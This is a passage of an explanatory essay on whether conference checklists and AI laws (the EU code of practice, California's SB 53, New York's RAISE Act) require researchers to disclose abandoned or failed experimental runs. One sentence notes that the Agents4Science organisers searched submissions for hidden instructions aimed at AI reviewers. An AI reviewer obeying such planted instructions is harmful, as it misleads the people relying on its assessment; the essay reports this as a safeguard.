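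An author could comply by writing that the whole project used three times the reported computing power. A referee would learn that two thirds of the project's computing went to work outside the reported experiments, but not how many runs that included or what their results were. Another checklist question covers how the authors chose their hyperparameters, which is part of the selection rule. NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they omit the checklist, but it generally does not reject a paper because of a "no" answer.

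Agents4Science required two checklists. The organisers adapted one from NeurIPS, so it may have included the question about computing power. In the other, authors rated how much of each stage of the research AI had done, on a four-step scale from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI. The organisers rejected 62 of the 315 submissions as incomplete. They also searched for invented references and for hidden instructions to the AI reviewers. The conference's results page, *Paper Submissions*, has a column for an AI agent's audit of the submitted code.

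Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a detailed checklist on how people and AI divided the work. They don't mention requiring run lists or trace logs. A reader of the checklist might learn that AI did nearly all of the data analysis, but not how many analyses it tried.

The Conference for AI Scientists asks for slightly more. CAISc 2026's *Call For Papers* requires authors to document the AI models they used, how much autonomy they gave them, and "related AI use artifacts". That phrase could include trace logs, but the call doesn't define it or mention failed runs. Authors must also say where people intervened and provide the information others need to replicate the research process. Taken literally, replicating the process would require more than the winning run, but authors could easily read this requirement as a request for code and settings.

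Larger conferences have focused on who wrote the text. According to a University of Göttingen guide, ICLR 2026 requires authors to state how they used language models. AAAI-26 prohibits text generated by a language model unless it is part of the experimental analysis, but it allows authors to polish their own writing with one. An author could follow both rules and still report only one of 40 runs.

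### What the laws ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering unwelcome safety tests. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to keep a detailed description of the safety evaluations they carry out under the code, including the results, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. The EU's AI Office can ask to see this description.

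Signatories must also send the office a report on each such model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. The office can request more samples. This resembles the random sample of trace logs in the table, except that the company itself draws the first samples from within an evaluation, not from a list of all its runs.

Evaluations that the company ran as part of its risk assessment belong in this record, even if the results are embarrassing. Failed training recipes don't, nor do informal tests that the company never treated as part of the assessment. The code therefore covers some abandoned runs, but not the search behind a typical research paper.

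AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. If a company redacts one of these documents, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. That requirement doesn't cover records of the experiments behind the document. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that published one clean audit and concealed four bad ones might break that rule, but the state would first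 have to find out about the other four. An employee could report them, and the law protects some whistleblowers.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a stronger record-keeping duty than California's. Developers would have had to record the specific tests and results used in their safety assessments, in enough detail for others to repeat the testing, and keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. But the bill covered only tests used in an assessment, so it might still have let a developer leave out a test it had run and then set aside.

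Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its text with California's. They compromised by replacing much of the text with similar language but keeping several of their own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). MultiState adds that the final law leaves out the third-party audits in earlier drafts. An outside auditor would have been the obvious person to request missing runs.

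Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) lists the main duties in the final law. Large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must publish reports on their models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. None of these duties requires a list of experiments, and the public can't use the state's records law to obtain the incident reports.

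The act also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The models that Anthropic's agents trained in August have 2 to 7 billion parameters and almost certainly fall far below that threshold. A developer could therefore test a safety method on small models and report the best of 150 attempts without having to tell New York about the other 149.
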